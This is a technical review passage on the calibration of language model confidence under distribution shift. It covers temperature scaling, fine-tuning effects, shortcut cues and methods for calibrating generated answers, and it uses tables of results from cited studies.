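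A bound on the logits rules out the limit in Hein's theorem, but a classifier can still be confidently wrong well before that limit. Suppose a hidden state has 3,072 entries, as in Phi-3.5-mini, with a largest scale of 1 and no offsets. Its length can reach $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. If the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has a length of 0.1, the margin can reach 5.5, which gives a confidence of 0.996.

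Experiments by Naim and colleagues show how bounded outputs can fail. They trained small transformers to infer a formula from examples in the prompt and predict its next value. On straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was about 0.00001. With coefficients up to ten times larger, the error was 27, compared with about 44 for always answering zero. The predictions levelled off at fixed values while the correct answers kept growing. Models trained without the final normalisation also failed on larger coefficients, so the bound wasn't the only cause. These models predict numbers and produce no confidence scores, so the result applies to classifiers only by analogy.

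### When confidence falls as it should

Some evidence suggests that confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions often moved towards each label's share of the training data. For a balanced two-class task, this means confidence near 0.5. In their image models, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller internal values, so the constants learned in training increasingly determined the output. Networks with layer normalisation behaved similarly.

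Only one of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues used was text. It contained Amazon reviews, which they classified with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the reviews from new users that the model had misclassified. Misclassified texts tend to get lower confidence even without a shift, so this result is weak evidence about language models. They also report exceptions. A model that estimated age from photographs moved further from its default answer as speckled noise increased, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

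In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They found that softmax confidence fails more because the final hidden states of unfamiliar inputs overlap those of the training data than because of extrapolation. A bizarre input gets high confidence if the network represents it much like an ordinary one. They also found less overlap in networks that had been pre-trained and then fine-tuned.

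### What fine-tuning erases

He, Chen and Zhu (2023) report in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on the task at hand, can increase the overlap again. They first tested RoBERTa on its pre-training task, filling in hidden words. Across seven datasets, its ECE ranged from 2.7 to 7.5 points with 15% of the words hidden, and from 4.3 to 10.1 points with half of them hidden.

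They then fine-tuned the model to recognise paraphrases among QQP's question pairs. Its ECE was 2.4 on QQP and 10.1 on TwitterPPDB. They also gave it Wikipedia passages, for which neither label makes sense. Throughout training, its average confidence was higher on these passages than on either paraphrase dataset, reaching nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. In two-dimensional plots, the hidden states for the three sources became harder to tell apart.

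The comparison with hidden-word prediction is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ and TwitterPPDB already had the highest ECE of the datasets before fine-tuning. TwitterPPDB also uses a different definition of paraphrase from QQP, which accounts for some of the classifier's errors. The Wikipedia result is stronger evidence, since confidence near 100% could not be justified there.

If fine-tuning damages useful features, then methods that preserve them should improve calibration. He and colleagues tested several. Adapters and LoRA freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. Pre-trained weight decay penalises movement away from the original weights, and Mixout randomly restores some of them during training. Joint learning continues the hidden-word task alongside classification, using either the task's own text or Wikipedia. The table gives ECE on familiar data,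 then on shifted data:

| Method | SNLI / MNLI | QQP / TwitterPPDB | SWAG / HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 10.1 | 1.4 / 8.8 |
| Adapters | 1.3 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 9.8 | 3.3 / 11.1 |
| LoRA | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 8.6 | 5.1 / 4.4 |
| Pre-trained weight decay | 1.7 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 8.0 | 1.3 / 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.7 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 5.8 | 0.8 / 7.5 |
| Joint learning, task text | 0.7 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 6.5 | 0.9 / 7.6 |
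| Joint learning, Wikipedia | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 5.2 |

Most of the methods help, although adapters made calibration worse on both SWAG and HellaSWAG. Joint learning with Wikipedia text reduced ECE on TwitterPPDB from 10.1 to 1.3 with almost no change in accuracy. It isn't clear that preserved features explain all of this improvement, because the joint objective also penalises large hidden states, which may reduce margins directly. The jointly trained model was also less confident on the unrelated passages, but those came from the same Wikipedia collection as some of its training text, so they aren't an independent test.

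Newer and larger models have the same problem. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, again assuming overconfidence in every bin:

| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 6.5 | 99% |
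| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7 | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3 | 98% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 | 97% |

Accuracy falls by 21 points from the first row to the last, while confidence falls by about two. Xie and colleagues did this fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights, and overconfidence still occurred.

They also found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning. After that, ECE rose while accuracy improved little. They therefore trained the model to stay close to the predictions and features of an early version of itself. This reduced ECE to 9.3 on ARC-Challenge and 12.5 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was two points lower on ARC-Challenge and one point higher on CommonsenseQA.

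Forgetting may not be the only reason confidence stays high. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning examples that match what a language model has already learned cause overconfidence, while examples with new information improve calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, also harms calibration.

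### Shortcuts that pass the calibration test

A classifier can also be confident on unfamiliar text because the text contains a familiar cue. Suppose 95% of the training reviews with an exclamation mark are positive, and the classifier labels every such review "positive" with confidence 0.95. It is calibrated on these reviews, so post-hoc calibration has nothing to correct. Moving from reviews to tweets is another case of covariate shift. If people on Twitter also use exclamation marks to complain, perhaps only 60% of tweets with one are positive, but the classifier's confidence is still 0.95.

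Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such cues in five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the three tokens that contributed most to it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. On AG News, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcuts by this measure, while every model had an ECE of about 1 point. The models associated words such as "President" and "Minister" with world news, and misclassified articles on other topics that contained these words.

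The measure is broad enough to count "awesome" as a shortcut to "positive", just as it counts an exclamation mark, although the word is reasonable evidence of sentiment. Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. BERT had the most shortcuts of the five models on both a grammar task and a question-sorting task, yet its ECE was the lowest on the grammar task and by far the highest, at 39 points, on the question-sorting task.

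Some of their ECE figures also look wrong. They report an ECE of 45 points for RoBERTa on SST-2, while *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.1. RoBERTa was right about 94% of the time, so an ECE of 45 points would require nearly all its confidences to be close to 50%, which is implausible for a fine-tuned model. The AG News result still shows that a model can have a low ECE while relying heavily on cues. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Moon and colleagues that keywords from the training data can make a model overconfident even on out-of-distribution text.

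Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this effect in a controlled experiment. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people, in which a surname determined attributes such as the city of birth with a chosen probability. They then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. When surnames carried no information, some detection methods, including ones based on the model's output probabilities, could flag the made-up answers. When the probability was 0.9, most methods failed because a familiar surname was enough to make the model confident in its answer about an unfamiliar person.

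They found a similar pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions. The more often the subjects of a question and its answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when wrong. For the two open models, most methods of detecting wrong answers did barely better than chance where this overlap was highest. The overlap is only a rough measure of misleading associations, so the evidence that these associations cause the confidence comes mainly from the invented biographies.

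*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing shortcuts without retraining. A second model rewrites the input with the cue changed, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over the rewrites. It performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the misleading correlation, but someone has to identify the cue first.

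## Temperature scaling on shifted data

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by a single fitted number, the temperature $T$. Temperatures above 1 lower the classifier's confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether a two-class model's probabilities "vary too much". Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks. Because $T$ is fitted on the calibration set, the method works under shift only if the same temperature also suits the shifted data.

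### Fitting one number

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the classifier once over the calibration set and store the logits $z_i$ for each example, along with the correct label $y_i$.
2. Find the temperature with the lowest average log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

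3. For each new input, divide the logits by $\hat{T}$ before applying softmax.

Suppose the calibration set holds 100 reviews, all with a margin of 2.94, and the classifier labels 80 of them correctly. Without scaling, its confidence is 0.95 and the average log-loss is 0.64. At $T = 2.12$ the confidence is 0.80 and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50. At $T = 3$ the confidence drops to 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.51. Confidence matches accuracy exactly at $T = 2.12$ because all the margins are equal. Real margins vary, so a single temperature can match confidence to accuracy only on average.

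Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum a search finds is also the global minimum. The search is fast because it reuses the stored logits instead of rerunning the network. Desai and Durrett tried values of $T$ in steps of 0.01.

The fit goes wrong if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%. This can easily happen when the calibration set is small. A classifier that is 98% accurate has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 calibration examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a small penalty to the fit.

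Some commercial classifiers return only probabilities. Temperature scaling can use the logarithms of these probabilities in place of the logits, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the result is identical. However, a probability rounded to zero has no finite logarithm and stays at zero at any temperature. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested several such services and replaced the zeros with one in a million before fitting the temperature.

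### What a temperature can change

With two classes, the confidence after scaling depends only on the margin $m$ and on $T$:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A larger margin gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so $T$ never changes the order of predictions. It only changes the margin needed to reach a given confidence. A confidence of at least 0.95 requires a margin of at least $2.94\,T$, which is 6.2 at $T = 2.12$. Without scaling, a margin of 6.2 gives a confidence of 0.998.

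For selective classification with two classes, temperature scaling is therefore equivalent to making the acceptance threshold stricter or looser. If an operator keeps the threshold fixed at 0.95, a higher $T$ lowers the share of inputs accepted. If the operator instead picks the threshold that gives 95% accuracy on the calibration set, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, the classifier accepts the same inputs and makes the same mistakes with or without scaling.

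With three or more classes, the order across inputs can change, because confidence then depends on all the rivals and not only on the strongest. Suppose a classifier sorts articles into three topics:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The first article has one competing label with a score close to the top label's, and the second has two with scores much further below. Raising the temperature increases the probability of both distant labels enough that confidence in the second article's top label falls below confidence in the first's. A confidence threshold of 0.90 at $T = 1$ accepts only the second article, and a threshold of 0.70 at $T = 2$ accepts only the first.

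Changing the temperature does not change the predicted label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction for which this always holds. The general linear correction, matrix scaling, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. It has 22,650 parameters for the 150 intents of CLINC, and it can change the predicted label. Guo and colleagues found that it did worse than a single temperature, though later work has made it competitive by penalising large corrections. Mattei and Loureiro also show that raising $T$ spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes for any input.

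Temperature scaling leaves the predicted labels unchanged, which limits what it can correct when the data shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it for BERT-style classifiers, but notes that with two classes it is a special case of Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The added number matters under label shift. In the earlier example, the odds that a review scored at 0.8 was positive fell from 4:1 to 4:9. Subtracting 2.2 (the logarithm of 9) from the margin in favour of "positive" makes this correction. No temperature can, because dividing the margin by a temperature moves the odds closer to or further from 1:1 but never past it.

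### The first test on pre-trained language models

Desai and Durrett's test is the usual reference for how temperature scaling behaves on shifted text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, five times each, and fitted the temperature on the development half of the same dataset. They then used that temperature on both the familiar and the shifted test data. Separately, they worked out which temperature would have suited each dataset best:

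| Test data | BERT: ECE before → after | BERT: best T | RoBERTa: ECE before → after | RoBERTa: best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 → 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.93 → 0.84 | 1.16 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 → 3.61 | 1.41 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 1.25 |
| QQP | 2.71 → 0.97 | 1.34 | 2.33 → 0.88 | 1.39 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 → 7.15 | 2.91 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 2.79 |
| SWAG | 2.49 → 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.76 → 0.76 | 1.10 |
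| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 → 12.83 | 3.61 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.77 |

On in-distribution data, temperature scaling brought ECE to around 1 point in every case. On shifted data, it halved BERT's ECE on MNLI, helped slightly on TwitterPPDB and gave no useful improvement on HellaSWAG.

The further the fitted temperature was below the one the shifted data needed, the more calibration error remained after scaling. On MNLI, BERT needed about 1.2 times the temperature fitted on SNLI, and scaling with the fitted temperature left an ECE of 3.6 points. On TwitterPPDB it needed 2.2 times the fitted temperature, and the remaining ECE was 7.2 points. On HellaSWAG it needed 3.6 times, and the remaining ECE was 12.8 points. The three datasets fall in the same order for RoBERTa.

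Such a shortfall can change confidence substantially. For a two-class classifier with a logit margin of 2.94, confidence is 95% at both $T = 1$ and $T = 0.99$, the temperature fitted on SWAG, but 69% at $T = 3.61$. Nothing in the SWAG data indicated that such a large correction would be needed.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may grow with the degree of shift. That is plausible, but the drop in accuracy is a poor predictor of the best temperature. BERT's accuracy fell from 90% on SNLI to 74% on MNLI, yet the best temperature rose only from 1.20 to 1.41 because confidence fell too. Between QQP and TwitterPPDB, accuracy fell by less than three points and the best temperature more than doubled. TwitterPPDB defines paraphrases differently from QQP, so a classifier trained on QQP can assign very high confidence to an answer that is wrong under TwitterPPDB's labels. Log-loss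 penalizes such answers heavily, and temperature scaling can reduce the penalty only by raising the temperature.

Some of these changes in ECE are smaller than the variation between runs. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) reprints the figures with standard deviations. On HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE varied by 2.8 points between runs, so the rise of 0.2 points after scaling is noise. On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE improved by 2.2 points, but it had varied by 3.2 points between runs before scaling.

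The temperature of 0.99 for SWAG is also odd. Dividing four logits by 0.99 changes the confidence by less than half a percentage point, so it can't have cut BERT's ECE from 2.5 to 0.9. Most likely, the five runs had different temperatures, some above 1 and some below, and 0.99 is their average.

### Why later studies disagree

Xiao and colleagues came out in favour of temperature scaling. They compared four ways of improving the confidence of five pre-trained models, with six runs each, on sentiment, entailment and sentence endings. The other three were:

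- averaging ten passes through the network with random parts of it switched off (MC dropout)
- averaging five separately fine-tuned models (an ensemble)
- treating the last layer's weights as uncertain and averaging 50 passes through it

Of the three methods, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) the most, and the reduction was larger on shifted data than on in-distribution data. The third method made calibration worse. Temperature scaling also took by far the least computation, since it needs one division per logit while the ensemble needs five models.

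Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that temperature scaling "performs poorly" when texts contain even slight noise. They based this on BERT's results on Emotion, where scaling reduced ECE only from 9.9 to 9.6 with 10% CharSwap noise and from 22.0 to 21.5 with 20%. They cite Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which reported the same weakness in earlier neural networks.

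Their full results are less negative. The table gives averages over four kinds of noise and five intensities, using temperatures fitted on clean text:

| Task | Model | Fitted T | ECE on noisy text before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | BERT | 1.52 | 13.3 → 7.9 |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 1.47 | 13.5 → 8.9 |
| AG News | BERT | 1.71 | 8.3 → 4.9 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 1.46 | 8.0 → 5.1 |
| Emotion | BERT | 1.03 | 21.7 → 21.2 |
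| Emotion | RoBERTa | 1.17 | 24.4 → 22.4 |

On QNLI and AG News, temperature scaling removed between a third and two fifths of the calibration error. It failed for BERT on Emotion because BERT was already well calibrated on clean tweets, with an ECE of 2.0. The best temperature for those tweets was 1.03, which is so close to 1 that scaling barely changes BERT's confidence on clean or noisy text.

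Desai and Durrett's results fit the same explanation. The two papers together cover twelve combinations of model and shifted data. In the three with the lowest fitted temperatures (0.99 to 1.10), scaling lowered ECE by less than one point or not at all. In the four with the highest (1.46 to 1.71), it lowered ECE by 2.9 to 5.4 points.

Temperature scaling can only remove overconfidence that the classifier already shows on the calibration set. Most fine-tuned models are somewhat overconfident there and more so on shifted data, so a temperature fitted on the calibration set usually helps a little on both. This is enough to explain Xiao and colleagues' finding. Scaling does not correct overconfidence that appears only after the shift, so it does not help a classifier that looked well calibrated beforehand.

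The two papers also judge success differently. Xiao and colleagues compare ECE with and without scaling, while Zhang and colleagues look at how much ECE remains after scaling. Scaling lowered BERT's ECE on TwitterPPDB from 8.5 to 7.2, which is an improvement by the first standard but a failure by the second.

The kind of shift determines how much new overconfidence there is to correct. Moving from image captions to other genres added little overconfidence. Typing errors added much more on Emotion than on AG News, probably because a tweet's emotion may depend on a single word, while a news article contains many clues to its topic. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the degree of shift affects calibration. Zhang and colleagues varied the degree of shift and proposed raising the temperature as the measured shift increases.

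Park and Caragea also tested temperature scaling on BERT trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. This model was badly calibrated even on SWAG, with an ECE of 7.1, so temperature scaling had an error to correct there. It lowered ECE to 2.1 on SWAG and from 10.9 to 4.2 on HellaSWAG, the shifted data where it had done nothing for ordinary BERT.

### Label smoothing

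Label smoothing reduces confidence during training instead of afterwards. With three classes, Desai and Durrett replaced the target probabilities 1, 0, 0 with 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, so that training no longer rewarded near-certain predictions. On familiar data, BERT's ECE was 6.3 to 10.0 points with label smoothing, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 without it. On shifted data, label smoothing usually helped. BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG fell from 12.6 to 5.7 and RoBERTa's from 11.9 to 2.1, although RoBERTa's ECE rose slightly on MNLI. Xiao and colleagues also found that label smoothing improved calibration out of domain. This pattern is expected of a method that lowers confidence whether or not accuracy falls. Label smoothing can also reduce accuracy, and in Park and Caragea's comparison BERT's accuracy on SWAG dropped from 79% to 75%.

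### Results from newer classifiers

Recent studies show the same pattern on other tasks. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained BERT-style models to sort Reddit posts by the mental-health community they came from. On posts like those used in training, the fitted temperatures for twelve models were between 1.32 and 1.52. They then tested four of these models on a separate Reddit collection that covers only two of the four classes, so the mix of labels changed too. Temperatures fitted on part of that collection ranged from 1.76 to 2.40.

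They also averaged the scaled probabilities of three models. The average was slightly underconfident on familiar posts, where the best temperature was 0.89, and overconfident on the outside posts, where it was 1.50. Using 0.89 on the outside posts would have raised confidence that was already too high, so temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the direction of the error changes.

Refitting on labelled outside posts halved the average's ECE, from 6.6 to 3.3 points. The test had only 916 posts, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score roughly 3 points on a sample of that size, so little miscalibration may have remained.

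*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that temperature scaling transfers to a new domain where other methods fail. On shifted text, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well it finds the texts in each category without false alarms. Platt scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function), both fitted on familiar data, raised the score only to about 0.22. Temperatures and acceptance thresholds fitted separately for each category raised it to 0.70.

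However, these temperatures and thresholds came from 172 examples that appear to belong to the shifted dataset, so this is refitting on new labels, not transfer. The temperatures also should not have mattered. For a yes-or-no category, accepting when the scaled confidence exceeds $t$ is the same as accepting when the raw logit exceeds $T \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, so a freely chosen threshold can accept the same examples without a temperature. Perhaps the temperatures mattered because the threshold search was too coarse to separate raw scores crowded near 0 and 1, and scaling spread those scores out.

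Refitting the temperature is a reasonable response to shift if labels are available. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends fitting a new temperature for every dataset or domain as standard practice. A rough estimate doesn't need many labels. In the earlier example with 80 correct answers out of 100, the accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, which puts the temperature between about 1.8 and 2.6. But someone has to notice the shift and then label the new texts, and by then the classifier may have been overconfident for months.

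Šuppa and Kopčan used recent Qwen language models as classifiers, fitted one temperature per task on English, and applied it without refitting to twelve languages, including English. On MASSIVE, where the model picks one of 60 intents, the ECE of Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 13 to 20 points across the languages before scaling and from 3 to 9 afterwards. The fitted temperature was 0.65, so the model had been underconfident in English. Its confidence came from the average log-probability per token of each option's text, which tends to produce similar scores for all 60 options in any language. That would explain why one temperature worked well in every language.

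On XNLI, a multilingual test of entailment, the same procedure only lowered ECE from 13–35 to 12–30 points across twelve languages. English is one of the twelve, so the temperature failed on familiar data too, and the shift can't be the only cause. A bias towards one of the three labels would have this effect, because dividing the logits by a temperature can't remove it.

They also tested models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option that an application lists. For each model and task, they fitted a temperature on half of the English development data and, on the other half, a confidence threshold meant to allow 5% errors. The table shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, with the accepted share in brackets, for Perplexity's pplx-decider and a smaller model, Kev-4B:

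| Model and task | English | German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese | Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider, XNLI | 4.5% (93%) | 10.4% (89%) | 13.3% (82%) |
| Kev-4B, XNLI | 5.1% (78%) | 12.6% (72%) | 22.4% (52%) |
| pplx-decider, MASSIVE | 1.7% (59%) | 1.9% (54%) | 2.3% (43%) |
| Kev-4B, MASSIVE | 6.6% (49%) | 8.0% (43%) | 11.3% (23%) |

On XNLI, pplx-decider accepted almost as many answers in the five widely used languages as in English, but more than twice as many of the accepted answers were wrong. On MASSIVE, its error rate among accepted answers stayed well below 5% everywhere, but the shift lowered the share of answers it accepted. Kev-4B's error rate rose and its accepted share fell on both tasks. Each threshold came from only 250 English decisions, which could explain small departures from 5% but not a rise to 22%.

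## Calibrating generated answers across tasks and languages

A classifier divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels, but a language model that writes its own answer has no such list and can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The model's confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that mean Paris.

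The same problem arises when a generative model writes a label. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) note that "Negative" and "The review is negative" have different probabilities, though both express the same label. They pick one wording per label, compute its probability and divide it by the sum of the probabilities for all labels. Temperature scaling alone often did little for these scores. Adding a fitted offset for each label worked much better.

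Open questions have no fixed list of labels to normalize over, so Nakkiran and colleagues use sampling to estimate the total probability of all wordings of an answer. They have the model answer each question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia include "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" twice each, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Canberra is the most common answer, with a confidence of 0.6, even though "Sydney" is the most common wording. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is correct on about 60% of the questions with this confidence.

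The result depends on the sampling temperature. Mattei and Loureiro note that users of language models mostly set it by hand, to control how varied the text is, instead of fitting it on labelled data. A lower temperature would make the ten answers more alike and raise the confidence.

### Cheaper sources of confidence

Generating fifty answers per question takes too much compute for most applications. Token probabilities require no extra compute, because the model already calculates them as it writes. Researchers usually take their geometric mean, so that answers don't score low just for being long. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

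Calibration depends on which tokens go into the mean. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of maths word problems. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, averaging over the tokens of the final number gave an ECE of 17 points, while averaging over the whole response gave 5. Averaging over the whole response was better for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Once a model has reached "so the total is", it gives the number it has worked out a probability close to 1, even if an earlier step was wrong.

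The model can also simply state a percentage. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared these sources on nine open reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
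| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7 | 66% |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 29.6 | 62% |
| Stated percentage | 26.8 | 64% |
| Agreement among 100 sampled answers | 9.0 | 84% |

Zollo and colleagues tried ten prompts for the stated percentage and kept the best, so bad wording probably doesn't explain why the percentage performed poorly.

### What post-training changes

Most pre-trained language models, or base models, go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

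Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in its most common answer to each question in a group, but is correct on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every text that expresses that answer would reduce the log-loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss. They argue that pre-training will find such adjustments if they are easy to learn. For them to be easy to learn, the model needs a good internal estimate of how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word.

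Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of minimising log-loss, so this argument for expecting calibration no longer applies. In one comparison, the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned through GSM8K problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it in well under 100% of samples.

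The theory only covers questions like those in the pre-training data, so it doesn't promise that a base model stays calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measures how much instruction tuning and the chat format worsen calibration in six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by about 4 points but also raised ECE by 13, and the chat format added almost 3 more points of ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to benchmark scoring, following an argument by Kalai and colleagues. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model trained to score well on them learns to guess.

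If base models are calibrated, they could perhaps score the answers of their post-trained versions. Two earlier papers proposed this, but Zollo and colleagues found that it fails for reasoning models. When the base version of Qwen3-8B scored the reasoning model's responses, the AUROC was 37%, so wrong responses usually got the higher probability. This is probably because long chains of reasoning differ from the base model's training text, which would make this another failure under distribution shift.

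### Moving a fitted correction to new questions

For generated answers, the calibration set consists of answers marked right or wrong. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression and temperature scaling on GSM8K or on GSMHard, a harder set, and applied each correction unchanged to the other. They used the tokens of the final answer. Adding their reported changes to the original ECE gives approximate results:

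| Model and test set | Uncorrected | Isotonic, same set | Isotonic, other set | Temperature, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 62 | 6 | 41 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17 | 6 | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 30 | 8 | 26 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 6 | 2 | 30 | 5 |

Ma and colleagues describe the transfer as asymmetric because corrections fitted on GSM8K help on GSMHard, while the reverse mostly hurts. But the error left after isotonic regression is similar in both directions, and close to the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Llama was right on 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard, a difference of 47 points. Nearly all of its raw confidences were close to 1, so isotonic regression probably gave most answers the average accuracy of the set it was fitted on. The asymmetry arises mainly because the uncorrected confidence was 62 points off on GSMHard but only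 17 on GSM8K.

Applying one model's correction to another can be worse still. On GSM8K, the fitted temperature was 3.9 for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama. Using Qwen's temperature for Llama raised ECE to about 82 points, which means Llama's confidence was near zero although it was right 82% of the time. Too high a temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

Corrections transfer better between similar sets of questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a calibrator called TAC, which also needs marked answers, on three sets of factual questions. It reports that fitting TAC on one set lowered ECE on another by 14 points on average. Transfer worked best between TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science), and less well to or from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. *Future Confidence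 Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests transfer between less similar tasks (factual recall, logic and maths) using confidence estimators trained on hidden states, and finds no consistent improvement.

A model update is a smaller change than a switch to another model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model on answers from one stage of a model's training and used it at other stages. The confidence model's ECE stayed between 9 and 12 points, but it was less consistent on models trained with a different reinforcement learning method.

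These experiments use open models because most of the methods need token probabilities or hidden states. There is less evidence on closed frontier models. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the ConfidenceBench benchmark scores the confidence percentages that frontier models output, but doesn't test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

### Calibrating without marked answers

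Zollo and colleagues developed BASC (Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration) for cases where nobody has marked the answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model would repeat a given answer 70% of the time if asked again. A single repeat either agrees or disagrees, so it is a poor estimate of that rate. But if 100 questions have similar scores and the repeat agrees on 70 of them, the average agreement for that score is about 0.7. Two answers per question are therefore enough if there are many questions.

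The method has two stages:

1. Give each answer a score. BASC-TP uses the token probabilities of the whole response. BASC-L trains a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's hidden state at the last token.
2. On separate questions, fit isotonic regression from the score to agreement. The fitted value is the confidence.

Afterwards, the model needs to write only one answer per question. BASC is post-hoc. In the main experiments, it used 400 unlabeled questions with two answers each. A variant that uses another model's embeddings of the question and answer performed about as well as BASC-L, so the method can also work with models available only through an API.

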